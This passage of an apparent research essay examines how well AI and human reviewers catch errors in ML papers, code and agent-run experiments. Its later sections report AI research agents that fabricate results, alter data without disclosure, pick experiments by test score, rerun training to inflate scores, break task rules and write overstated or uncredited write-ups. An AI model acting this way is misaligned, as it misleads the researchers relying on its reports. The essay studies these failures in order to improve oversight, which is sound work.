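If checking one flag takes time *t* and the checker's precision is *p*, a person spends an average of *t*/*p* per confirmed error. The table uses the precision of o3 on SPOT and of the GPT-5 checker, with assumed checking times.

| Time to check one flag | 6.1% precision | 83.2% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.1 hours per confirmed error | 18 minutes per confirmed error |
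| 2 hours | 33 hours per confirmed error | 2.4 hours per confirmed error |

A person has to check an average of about 16 flags to find one real error at the lower precision, and 1.2 at the higher precision.

However, many confirmed errors are trivial. Bianchi and colleagues found 86 substantive errors among 316 flags. If each flag took 15 minutes to check, a person would spend about 55 minutes for every substantive error found. The GPT-5 checker costs less than $0.50 per paper, or at most $1,250 for all 2,500 papers, but checking its roughly 11,650 flags at the same rate would take a person about 2,900 hours.

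Running a checker repeatedly finds more errors but can greatly increase the time needed to check its flags. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that, in each run, raises ten flags and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. Ten runs produce about 100 flags and find one critical error on average. Checking those flags at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours. If the runs are independent, there is also a 35% chance that none of the 100 flags is the critical error.

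The time needed to check a flag depends on who checks it. An author can often dismiss a mistaken flag within a minute, while an outsider first has to understand the argument. If the flag concerns an experiment, the outsider may also have to obtain the code and retrain the model, which can take far longer than two hours. This is a good reason to give authors the flags before they submit, when they can still correct the paper.

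## How do human reviewers compare?

An AI reviewer that finds only 60% of planted errors may still find more than a human would. Since the 1990s, medical journals have tested their reviewers by sending them papers with planted errors.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) put 10 major and 13 minor errors in a fictitious report of a drug trial and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. About two-thirds of the 203 who replied didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors on average, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%.

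Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight errors in a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 replied. The average reviewer found two of the errors, and according to *The Peer Review Process*, none found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found.

The largest trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), randomly assigned *BMJ* reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. Each reviewer received three papers during the trial, each with nine major and five minor errors. On the first paper after the training, the two trained groups found about 3.1 and 3.0 of the major errors and the untrained group found 2.1, but this advantage had gone six months later. *What errors do peer reviewers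 detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyses the errors in more detail.

| Trial | Reviews per paper | Errors planted | Average found | Effect of the change tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | 3.4 | No change tested |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 | None from blinding or signing |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 | 9 major | 2.6 to 3.0 | About one more error after training, but not six months later |

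Reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the more serious errors. According to later summaries, training reviewers does little to help. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concludes from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection. Reviewers also miss flaws that occur naturally in papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

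### Why these scores are a weak yardstick

These figures describe ordinary peer review, not the best that people can do. The reviewers were volunteers who didn't know about the planted errors and spent little time on each paper. The untrained group in the *BMJ* trial averaged 109 minutes per paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may also stop looking, because that flaw is enough to reject the paper. This probably lowers the scores, but it can't explain most of the misses. In the trial by Baxt and colleagues, the reviewers who recommended acceptance had presumably found no fatal flaw, yet they missed 83% of the major errors.

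Journals also rarely rely on one reviewer. If three people each find 30% of the errors and their misses are independent, together they find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The true figure would be lower, because some errors are hard for everyone.

It is also unclear how well medical results carry over to machine learning. Reviewers of a drug trial routinely check for flawed randomisation, while an ML reviewer has to consider data leaks, tuning budgets and random seeds. The few human scores from ML tests come from small samples and more specific tasks. Human experts found 86% of the planted weaknesses in LimitGen, the test by Xu and colleagues, but they were told which aspect of each paper to criticise. This hint probably accounts for much of the difference from the medical trials.

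### Fifteen models and the *BMJ* papers

Ruslan Rust's team tested 15 language models on clinical trial papers, some of which came from the *BMJ* trial, and the models found 53% to 99% of the errors. The human reviewers' score of 27% is slightly below the averages above, perhaps because it includes the minor errors.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the score of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5. The *BMJ* errors have been published for years, so the models may have read about them during training. But Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in the older papers and 99% in those from 2026, according to GeekWeek's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*

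The humans and the models still worked under different conditions. But even if more time, payment and a warning about errors had doubled the human score to 54%, people would have roughly matched the weakest of the 15 models and remained far behind the strongest. Opus 5.5's lead in recall on these standard errors is therefore probably real. The comparison is weaker evidence of overall usefulness, because Гоменюк's account of the study gives no false alarm rates.

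Other tests are less favourable to AI. The weakest model Hamroun tested found 17.0% of the planted flaws, no better than the *BMJ*'s volunteers, although the two tests used different papers and flaws.

### Which review do readers prefer?

Most direct comparisons measure which review is better, not which one found more errors. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays experts well to help authors before submission. The service had collected 134 human reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

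In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, weaknesses and sources. A review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it whichever review came first. When GPT-5.5 could also see the manuscript, the AI review won in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

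An AI judge might favour AI writing, so three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews each without knowing which review was which. They chose the AI review 26 times out of 30, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026). The sample of papers is small, but the editors' preference matched GPT-5.5's. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human reviews.

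That last result is evidence of higher precision. The study can't measure recall, because nobody had a list of the errors in the drafts. The service had also asked its reviewers to help authors revise, rather than to find whatever could invalidate the result. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) calls the study a limited demonstration that AI can help improve papers, and argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor.

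How much does a reader's preference reveal about errors found? *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between editors' ratings of reviewers and the reviewers' ability to detect planted errors. If both measures follow bell curves, then for two randomly chosen reviewers, the one with the higher rating is also the better error-finder with probability

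1/2 + arcsin(0.53)/π ≈ 0.68.

A random choice would be right half the time. The link may be weaker when one reviewer is an AI that writes fluently whether or not it has found anything.

Smaller studies differ even on whether human or AI reviews are better. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviews on five of seven criteria. Both findings could be right, because the first study compared the points raised and the second compared editors' ratings. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, reports early ratings that favour AI, but from only five *BMJ* submissions.

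### Checking each criticism

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) came closer to counting real errors. They had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

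| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more likely to matter. King and Worthington found the opposite about correctness, possibly because they used a newer model and papers from other fields.

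Counted by number rather than percentage, the best human reviewers raised about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards as GPT-5.2 did, but Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper and set no limit for humans. GPT-5.2 might have caught up without the limit, or its additional criticisms might have been worse. As with the Harvard drafts, there was no complete list of flaws, so recall can't be calculated from either total.

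In the same study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in about 21% of the pairs of criticisms compared, while two humans did so in about 3%. Replacing one human with an AI changed the variety of criticisms very little, but replacing all the humans would reduce it. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised, and 82% of those were correct.

### The AI reviews at AAAI-26

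The largest trial of AI peer review within AI research took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on an OpenAI model that reviewed all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review, in less than a day and for under $1 per paper. The system examined each paper in five stages, including one for the experiments and one for correctness, then criticised and revised its own draft. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation.

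In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was for identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors of their own and to overemphasise minor issues.

The survey measured respondents' impressions, and respondents knew which reviews were AI-generated. The comparison is also confounded, because paper authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors judge all reviews of their own papers more harshly than committee members do, the human reviews will look worse for that reason alone. Biswas and colleagues also analyzed the two groups separately, and the gaps between ratings of human and AI reviews were larger among authors than among committee members.

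Committee members' answers suggest that human and AI reviewers miss different things. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. In a separate test, the system found 64% of 783 planted errors, but Biswas and colleagues report no human score on the same papers.

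### Designing a fair human baseline

A fair comparison for ML would give people and AI systems the same papers, instructions and materials, including any access to code or web search. Half the papers should be sound, as far as experts can tell, and the other half should each contain a known flaw serious enough to change the conclusion. Acceptance decisions would be a poor substitute for known flaws because conference committees often disagree about the same papers.

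Testers should recruit human reviewers based on performance rather than seniority. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) studied 306 reviewers and found that academic rank and formal training in statistics did not predict the quality of their reviews. Having candidates review a practice paper with known errors would be a better filter, provided testers report how many candidates failed.

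The ERROR project, described in *Pandora's Box* (2024), pays people to check influential psychology papers and adds a bonus for each error they find. A bonus alone rewards flagging everything, so a test should also deduct money for false alarms. With a bonus *b* and a deduction *c*, reviewers can expect to profit from reporting a suspected error only if they think the probability that it is real is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). If both are $20, the threshold is 50%.

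Reviewers could submit their findings after two hours and again after a full day. A single short limit would understate human ability on hard bugs, since the bugs in OpenAI's debugging evaluation took researchers hours to days. Testers should also record the AI's running time and cost.

Each reviewer should rank a limited number of objections, so that no one scores higher just by listing more. Before grading, an editor should rewrite all the objections in the same format and style to hide who wrote them. Experts should then check any objection that isn't on the list of known flaws.

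With 200 flawed and 200 sound papers, 100 people could review four papers each. If they found half the flaws, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, or somewhat more because each person reviews several papers. The two-hour stage would take 800 hours of work. Having three people review every paper would triple that, but it would also allow a comparison of a human panel with a single AI reviewer and with a panel of people and AI.

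## Does running the code reveal more than reading the paper?

A reviewer can find an error only if it leaves a trace in the material they have. Most reviewers get little besides the paper. A colleague in the same lab could also read the code, check the logs of every run, or retrain the models.

### Four levels of evidence

The table lists separate examples of errors in the email experiment, with the level at which a checker could first confirm each one. At each level, the checker still has the material from earlier levels.

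| Material added | Error that a checker can now confirm | Why not earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | The team promises better detection "for any business" after testing at one company | |
| The code and data | A misspelt column name blanks every subject line | The paper describes what the team meant to do |
| Logs of all runs | The team trained with five seeds and reported the best one | The code is the same whichever run the team reports |
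| New experiments | The baseline also reaches 91% when it gets the subject text | Nobody has run that version |

A careful reader may suspect an error but need to run the code to confirm it. For example, the paper may reveal that the baseline never received the subject line, but only a new run can show whether this omission explains the gain.

Rerunning the team's own code can show that it produced the reported numbers, but not that it tests the claim. If a column name is misspelt, for example, the program will give the same score again, and a reviewer could mistake this for confirmation.

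### Four failures in automated research

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a whole ML project and write the paper. They looked for four failures: poor choice of benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores. They invented a task so that the systems couldn't have memorised the answers. In this task, a model has to learn a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

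In a test of benchmark choice, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 had to choose four of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, listed under random names with the best previous score on each. Agent Laboratory mostly chose by position, taking the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47.1% of the time when it could see the previous scores, and 18.0% when it couldn't.

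To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that has learned the rule perfectly then scores about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score suggests that it has seen the test labels. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 trained on the test data in 20 runs each. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four runs, after using only part of the supplied data or making up its own. It did not always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory changed the data in two runs and did not disclose this in either paper.

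The metrics test supplied two equally valid measures and mislabelled test items so that one would look worse. The systems chose between the measures arbitrarily and didn't consistently pick the flattering one. When one measure was listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When the other was listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both with different measures in 16 of 40 runs.

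The last test used sets of five finished experiments, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. Luo and colleagues reversed only the test scores and had each system choose the best experiment again. Test scores shouldn't influence this choice, so each system's choices should have stayed the same.

| System | Chose the experiment with the best validation score: before, after | Chose the one with the worst: before, after |
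|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5%, 43.5% | 1.0%, 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0%, 31.5% | 0%, 49.0% |

This is probably the most serious of the four failures, because it comes from the design of the systems and can inflate the scores in any paper they write.

### How much do logs and code help?

Luo and colleagues then had an AI checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for the four failures in the systems' projects. For each failure, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it. They told the checker which failure to look for and gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

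| Failure | Recall, paper alone | False alarm rate, paper alone | Recall, with logs and code | False alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Giving the checker the logs and code raised its overall accuracy from 51.4%, about the level of guessing, to 74.0%. If 30% of projects were flawed, 53% of its flags would be correct with the logs and code, compared with 31% with the paper alone.

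Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers made the examples. They planted some failures by editing the code and logs, and they don't mention changing the papers to match. If a paper contained no trace of the failure, no reader could have done better than guessing. Papers can also lack any trace of natural errors, so the result is still a good reason to share the full record. The experiment doesn't show whether the logs or the code helped more, because the checker always received both. Newer models would probably make better use of both.

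*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step, and separate audit agents that search these records. The proportion of findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high for people with an audit agent as for people with only the paper and code. The first group had both fuller records and an AI to search them, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The audit agents also found a case where the system had used the test set while developing a model. The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked access to the test set and reran the affected work.

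AI reviewers are also more likely than most people to open the code. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one scientist wrote that checking the code fully confirmed a claim of data leakage. Another hadn't read the code and had asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether the AI reviewer was right.

### When the paper and the code disagree

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, tested whether models notice that a paper and its code describe different methods. They distinguish three kinds of mismatch:

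- The code does something different. The email paper says the team chose its settings by validation accuracy, but the code uses test accuracy.
- The paper omits an important step. The code drops every email without a subject line.
- The code omits a step. The paper says the team removed duplicates, but no code does so.

Their benchmark has 92 natural mismatches between paper and code, taken from GitHub and from attempts to reproduce papers, and 543 that GPT-5 inserted. The best of the 22 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the natural ones. Steps missing from the paper were the hardest to catch. Most details of a program don't belong in a paper, so the model has to identify which ones do.

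Without the paper, the leading models' recall on natural mismatches fell by an average of 19.2 percentage points, or about half. They could still find some mismatches because code often comes with a summary of the method, and the paper may have been in their training data. The benchmark excludes ordinary bugs, so a model could do well on it and still miss a bug such as a misspelt column name.

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved on these results using GPT-5.4 and a search in both directions. Some agents check whether the paper's claims appear in the code, and others check whether important steps in the code appear in the paper.

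| Method | Natural mismatches found, of 92 | False leads | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 | 5 | |
| Several agents searching in both directions | 69 | 24 | 46% |
| The full Dude system, which also checks for vague claims and trivial details | 74 | 5 | 7% |

The simple team of agents found 15 more mismatches than the single agent but raised 19 more false leads. Some false leads came from agents reading too much into a vague sentence, and others came from code details that no paper would mention. The full system filters out most of these false leads. It also uses fewer tokens than the simple team because its agents exchange structured files and record what they have already searched.

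### Do debugging tools help?

A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program at a chosen line and inspect its data. *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gave agents Python's standard debugger. In one example, a program crashed because it referred to a column called "Price". The agent paused the program, listed the columns and found that the right name was "prix". The same technique could expose the blank subject lines in the email experiment, but that program doesn't crash, so the agent would first need a reason to inspect the data.

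The main test used 300 problems from ordinary software. Each agent could take 50 steps and rewrite the code ten times.

| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

The debugger helped the reasoning models and Claude considerably, while GPT-4o did slightly worse when it had the tool from the start. The debugger made no clear difference on short programming exercises. Agents with the debugger were also prompted to gather information before rewriting the code, which may explain some of the improvement. These models are well over a year old, and current agents may depend less on such a tool or use it better.

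### Proving that a reported bug is real

A checker can save people work by supplying a demonstration with each bug report. For the extra softmax, a single calculation shows that the loss for a perfect prediction is 1.46 when it should be almost zero.

*WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can expose 1,300 bugs planted in six Java projects. The agent is told each bug's type and location, and has to write an input and a test that make the program fail visibly. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of cases, and the weakest in 18.2%. Giving agents a list of the functions that run on the way to the bug raised success by only 2.2 to 4.7 percentage points. For one type of bug, Codex succeeded in 80% of cases when that list had at most 40 functions, but in 52% when it had more than 120.

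A missing demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a report is false. Suppose a checker reports 100 bugs, 60 of them real, and a laboratory investigates only those that come with a demonstration. If demonstrations succeed for 68.9% of real bugs, the laboratory would discard about 19 of the 60. Every case in the benchmark contains a real bug, so the results don't show how often an agent would build a misleading demonstration for a false report.

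Many ML errors are also harder to demonstrate than a bug in a Java function. To prove that an undertuned baseline explains a gain, for example, someone has to tune the baseline and retrain it, perhaps with several seeds.

### When is reading enough?

Reading is enough when the error is visible in the text or code alone, such as a contradiction between two tables or a program that selects features before splitting the data. Someone has to run the experiment to learn how much the error changed the result.

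*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared several ways of checking reports on 74 small scientific programs, each with a sound report and a faulty one. In 49 of the faulty cases, the report, results file and log disagreed. In the other 25, all three gave the same wrong number. A simple script that traced each number to its source caught all 49 inconsistent cases and none of the 25 consistent ones. An AI model that read the files four times flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. Rerunning the programs caught all but four faults. In those four, the correct output was so close to zero that the comparison treated the altered value as equal to it.

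The AI model could do the calculations because the programs were small, but it could not work out by hand what accuracy a network should reach after training on 8,000 emails.

On full papers, a critical reading can catch more than an attempt to run the code. Yue and colleagues removed parts of their FactReview system to see how often it would label flawed or questioned claims as supported. When the system did not run code, this rate rose from 6.5% to 8.0% on the 28 papers that had code. When it skipped the check on experimental design, which only involves reading, the rate rose from 6.8% to 12.7% on all 300 papers. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of papers differ, and the benefit of running code was small partly because the code so often failed to run.

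### What running the code costs

FactReview completed at least one experiment for 14 of the 28 papers, but got valid evidence about a claim for only 8. Files were missing, software versions clashed and programs crashed. The agent could make up to three rounds of repairs, such as fixing software versions and file paths, but could not change the model, the data or the evaluation. These repairs raised the number of valid results from 24 to 36 of 56 planned tasks. Model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper, and the total cost was $14.40 per paper with a completed experiment.

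One of the papers describes a program that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. The code suggested that the program chose among fixed descriptions after receiving an instruction. The agent ran it with "university campus" and then "industrial district", and the descriptions that reached the rendering step were identical. Another check on the same paper was less conclusive because the agent couldn't explain why two runs gave image error scores of about 391 when the published score was 369. Such a gap may come from an error in the paper or a difference in setup, and finding out which can take longer than the original check.

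A run can also finish without testing the claim. In 30 attempts to reproduce research, *Beyond Execution* (2026) found that the most common failures were incomplete experiments (53.3%) and unannounced changes that weakened the procedure (20.0%). A test that checks only whether the program ended without an error misses both. An agent that may edit the code can also restore the expected score without removing the fault, as in *BuggyMLE*, so someone should compare the edited code with the original before accepting the new score.

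*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) proposes that conferences run the submitted code and link each claim to its evidence before human reviewers start. This would shift much of the work of fixing missing files and broken software to the authors, who can do it most easily. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs of AI-generated research too, which would expose discarded runs.

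### Reporting the budget and tools

The same checker can get very different scores depending on how many times it reads the code and how the tester words the task. On short general-purpose programs, Dong's AI checker found 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading and 30.0% over eight readings, with a false alarm rate of 16.0% over the eight. On scientific code, one version of the task opened with the whole research problem, and another named the single step the program was supposed to carry out. The second version lowered the false alarm rate from 68.7% to 36.0% but also lowered recall from 87.7% to 72.8%.

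The tests in this section also set very different limits.

| Test | What the checker could use | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Paper, or paper with logs and code | Reading only |
| Yuan and colleagues | Code, tests and a debugger | 50 steps and 10 rewrites |
| Qi and colleagues | Code, the bug's type and its location | 3 attempts of up to 30 minutes each |
| Yue and colleagues | Paper, and code with one GPU where available | 60 minutes and 10 million tokens per paper |

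A test report should state these limits along with the number of attempts, the cost and any hints given, such as the expected score or the type of fault. It should also give the false alarm rate, measured at the same settings as the recall.

To measure what each level of evidence adds, a tester could give one model the same sound and flawed projects four times, starting a fresh session each time. The model would see only the paper in the first round, get the code and data as well in the second, and get the logs too in the third. In the fourth, it could also run experiments. The tester should repeat this with a short and a long time limit. Under the short limit, the logs could lower the score, because reading them leaves less time for the code.

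## Do AI agents catch errors in their own experiments?

Most of the tests so far use someone else's work. An agent that runs its own experiments has to check work it has just produced, starting from the same assumptions that led to any errors in it.

### The same mistake in the program and the test

Suppose an agent writes the code for the email experiment and believes that the subject lines are in a column named `subject_line`. The column's real name is `subject`. The agent is careful, so it also writes a test:

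```python
def get_subject(email):
    return email.get("subject_line", "")  # the mistake

def test_get_subject():
    email = {"subject_line": "Refund", "body": "Where is my money?"}
    assert get_subject(email) == "Refund"  # passes
```

The test passes because the agent invented an email with the same wrong column name. On the real data, `get_subject` returns an empty string every time without crashing. Someone without the agent's mistaken belief might have tried the function on a real email and noticed the blank.

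The text in an agent's context also makes it harder for the agent to catch its own errors. By the time it reviews its experiment, the context contains its plan, its reasons for each choice and perhaps a draft conclusion, all written on the assumption that the experiment is sound. In *InquiTree*, models were worse at judging false results during a research run than in isolation.

A good score gives the agent a reason to stop looking for bugs. Suppose half of all bugs raise the score and half lower it. The agent searches for a bug after 80% of disappointing results but only 20% of good ones, and each search succeeds 70% of the time. About two-thirds of the remaining bugs would then be bugs that raise the score.

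### How much is a second check worth?

In the example of 1,000 reports, a checker with 70% recall missed 90 of the 300 flawed ones. Suppose a second checker, also with 70% recall, reads every report that the first one accepted. Let *m* be the share of flaws that each checker misses, here 30%, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same flaws. The second checker catches

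(1 − *m*)(1 − ρ)

of the flaws that the first one missed.

| Correlation between misses | Share of the 90 flawed reports that the second checker catches | Flawed reports left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 59 |
| 0.8 | 14% | 77 |
| 1 | 0% | 90 |

A less capable checker can therefore be the better choice for the second check. A checker with 50% recall whose misses are unrelated to the first checker's would catch 45 of the 90 flawed reports, while one with 70% recall and a correlation of 0.8 would catch 13. An agent that rereads its own experiment is probably near the bottom of the table, but none of the studies here measures the correlation for ML experiments.

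### The self-correction blind spot

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) traces early optimism about self-correction to two methods from 2023. Self-Refine had a model criticise and revise its own answer in a loop, and Reflexion gave agents verbal feedback on their attempts. But in 2024, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), researchers found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues that year found no convincing success with feedback from a prompted model alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

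An agent that runs experiments gets outside feedback, such as error messages and scores, but a silent bug may not show up in either.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes a model's ability to correct an error from its tendency to look for one. Tsui inserted the same errors into either a model's own answer or text from an outside source. Models often corrected the error in the outside text but left the identical one in their own answer. The rate of this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning.

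Correction markers are words such as "but" and "however" that signal a change of direction. The models used 179.5% more of them in response to outside errors than to their own on one set of maths problems, and 73.6% more on another. When Tsui inserted a marker into a model's answer, the model corrected more of its own errors. The models were therefore able to correct their own errors, and their wording suggests that they left errors in place because they seldom started to correct them.

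Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally. This comparison is less fair because it includes only errors that the models had already failed to correct, so their score on their own work was necessarily zero. The main results may also overstate the problem for current agents, which reason at length and often reconsider their steps. But a wrong step in a maths solution is easier to recognise than a confound in an experiment.

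### Results that no experiment produced

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collects 201 open-ended research tasks from workshops at three leading ML conferences. For the experiments, Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked on ten of the tasks. The paper reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. If that means eight of the ten tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

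The agents often made up results after their programs had failed to run, even though they had received the outside feedback that the earlier studies considered necessary. In these cases, they failed to act on an error rather than failing to notice it.

Newer agents seem to be much better at catching their own errors. In a study using Claude Opus 4.8, Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found five cases in which a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for a single job) invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents and caught all five. The agent and the researchers may both have missed other cases, but the researchers found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented experiments.

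### Two papers that their own reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent a research question from an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 for model use and rented GPUs. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. They did the engineering without help, except with one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools.

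The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results from 1 to 6, as if reviewing for the NeurIPS conference. One paper got a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The paper that scored 2 was about whether changes to a language model's weights can measure and control its personality traits. David Africa, who reviewed it, objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five main traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", and that the results did not extend to ten traits. The main measure was also potentially circular, because the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words in their output. A model could score well by picking up the vocabulary without the trait. Africa also criticised the small training sets and the dense, heavily hedged writing.

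For the other paper, the agent had to design a method that uses the internal workings of a model for tabular data to detect when the model becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried a handful of internal signals, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's alternative, which used only the model's outputs, closely resembled published methods. Its AUC was 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones (guessing scores 0.5).

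Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. But their main objections concern specific steps that other readers can check, and the agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of them. One AI review pointed out that six failed statistics do not show that no advantage exists.

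The agents caught some of their own errors. Repeating one experiment on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. The agent had reason to check because the new result contradicted its earlier conclusion. The choice of traits and the circular measure produced no such contradiction to prompt a check.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. Sol did find a dataset with real changes, but it used most of its budget trying ideas and had little left to test the best one properly.

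### What the agents left out of their reports

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a better way to train language models. Their results were compared with SDPO, a recent human method that the first two models had never seen. Training on code or maths usually gives a model only one score for each attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages, to show the model why an attempt failed (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

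On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and part of it broke the rules. When Epoch AI counted only the permitted part and compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents' write-ups overstated these results in two ways. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can raise the score by chance, just as picking the best of five seeds does. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new and useful the methods were. They described the methods in detail even though the methods had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had drawn on.

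The transcripts show that, without a reviewer's help, both agents recognised that rerunning would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye consider it unclear how far this was cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Like the agents that Fei and colleagues studied, both agents noticed a flaw and still reported the result.

Two newer models had probably read about SDPO during training, and still did not fully match it:

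- GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of all. It built its method from a partial copy of SDPO and even searched the code it was given for "SDPO", but never mentioned that its method came from earlier work.
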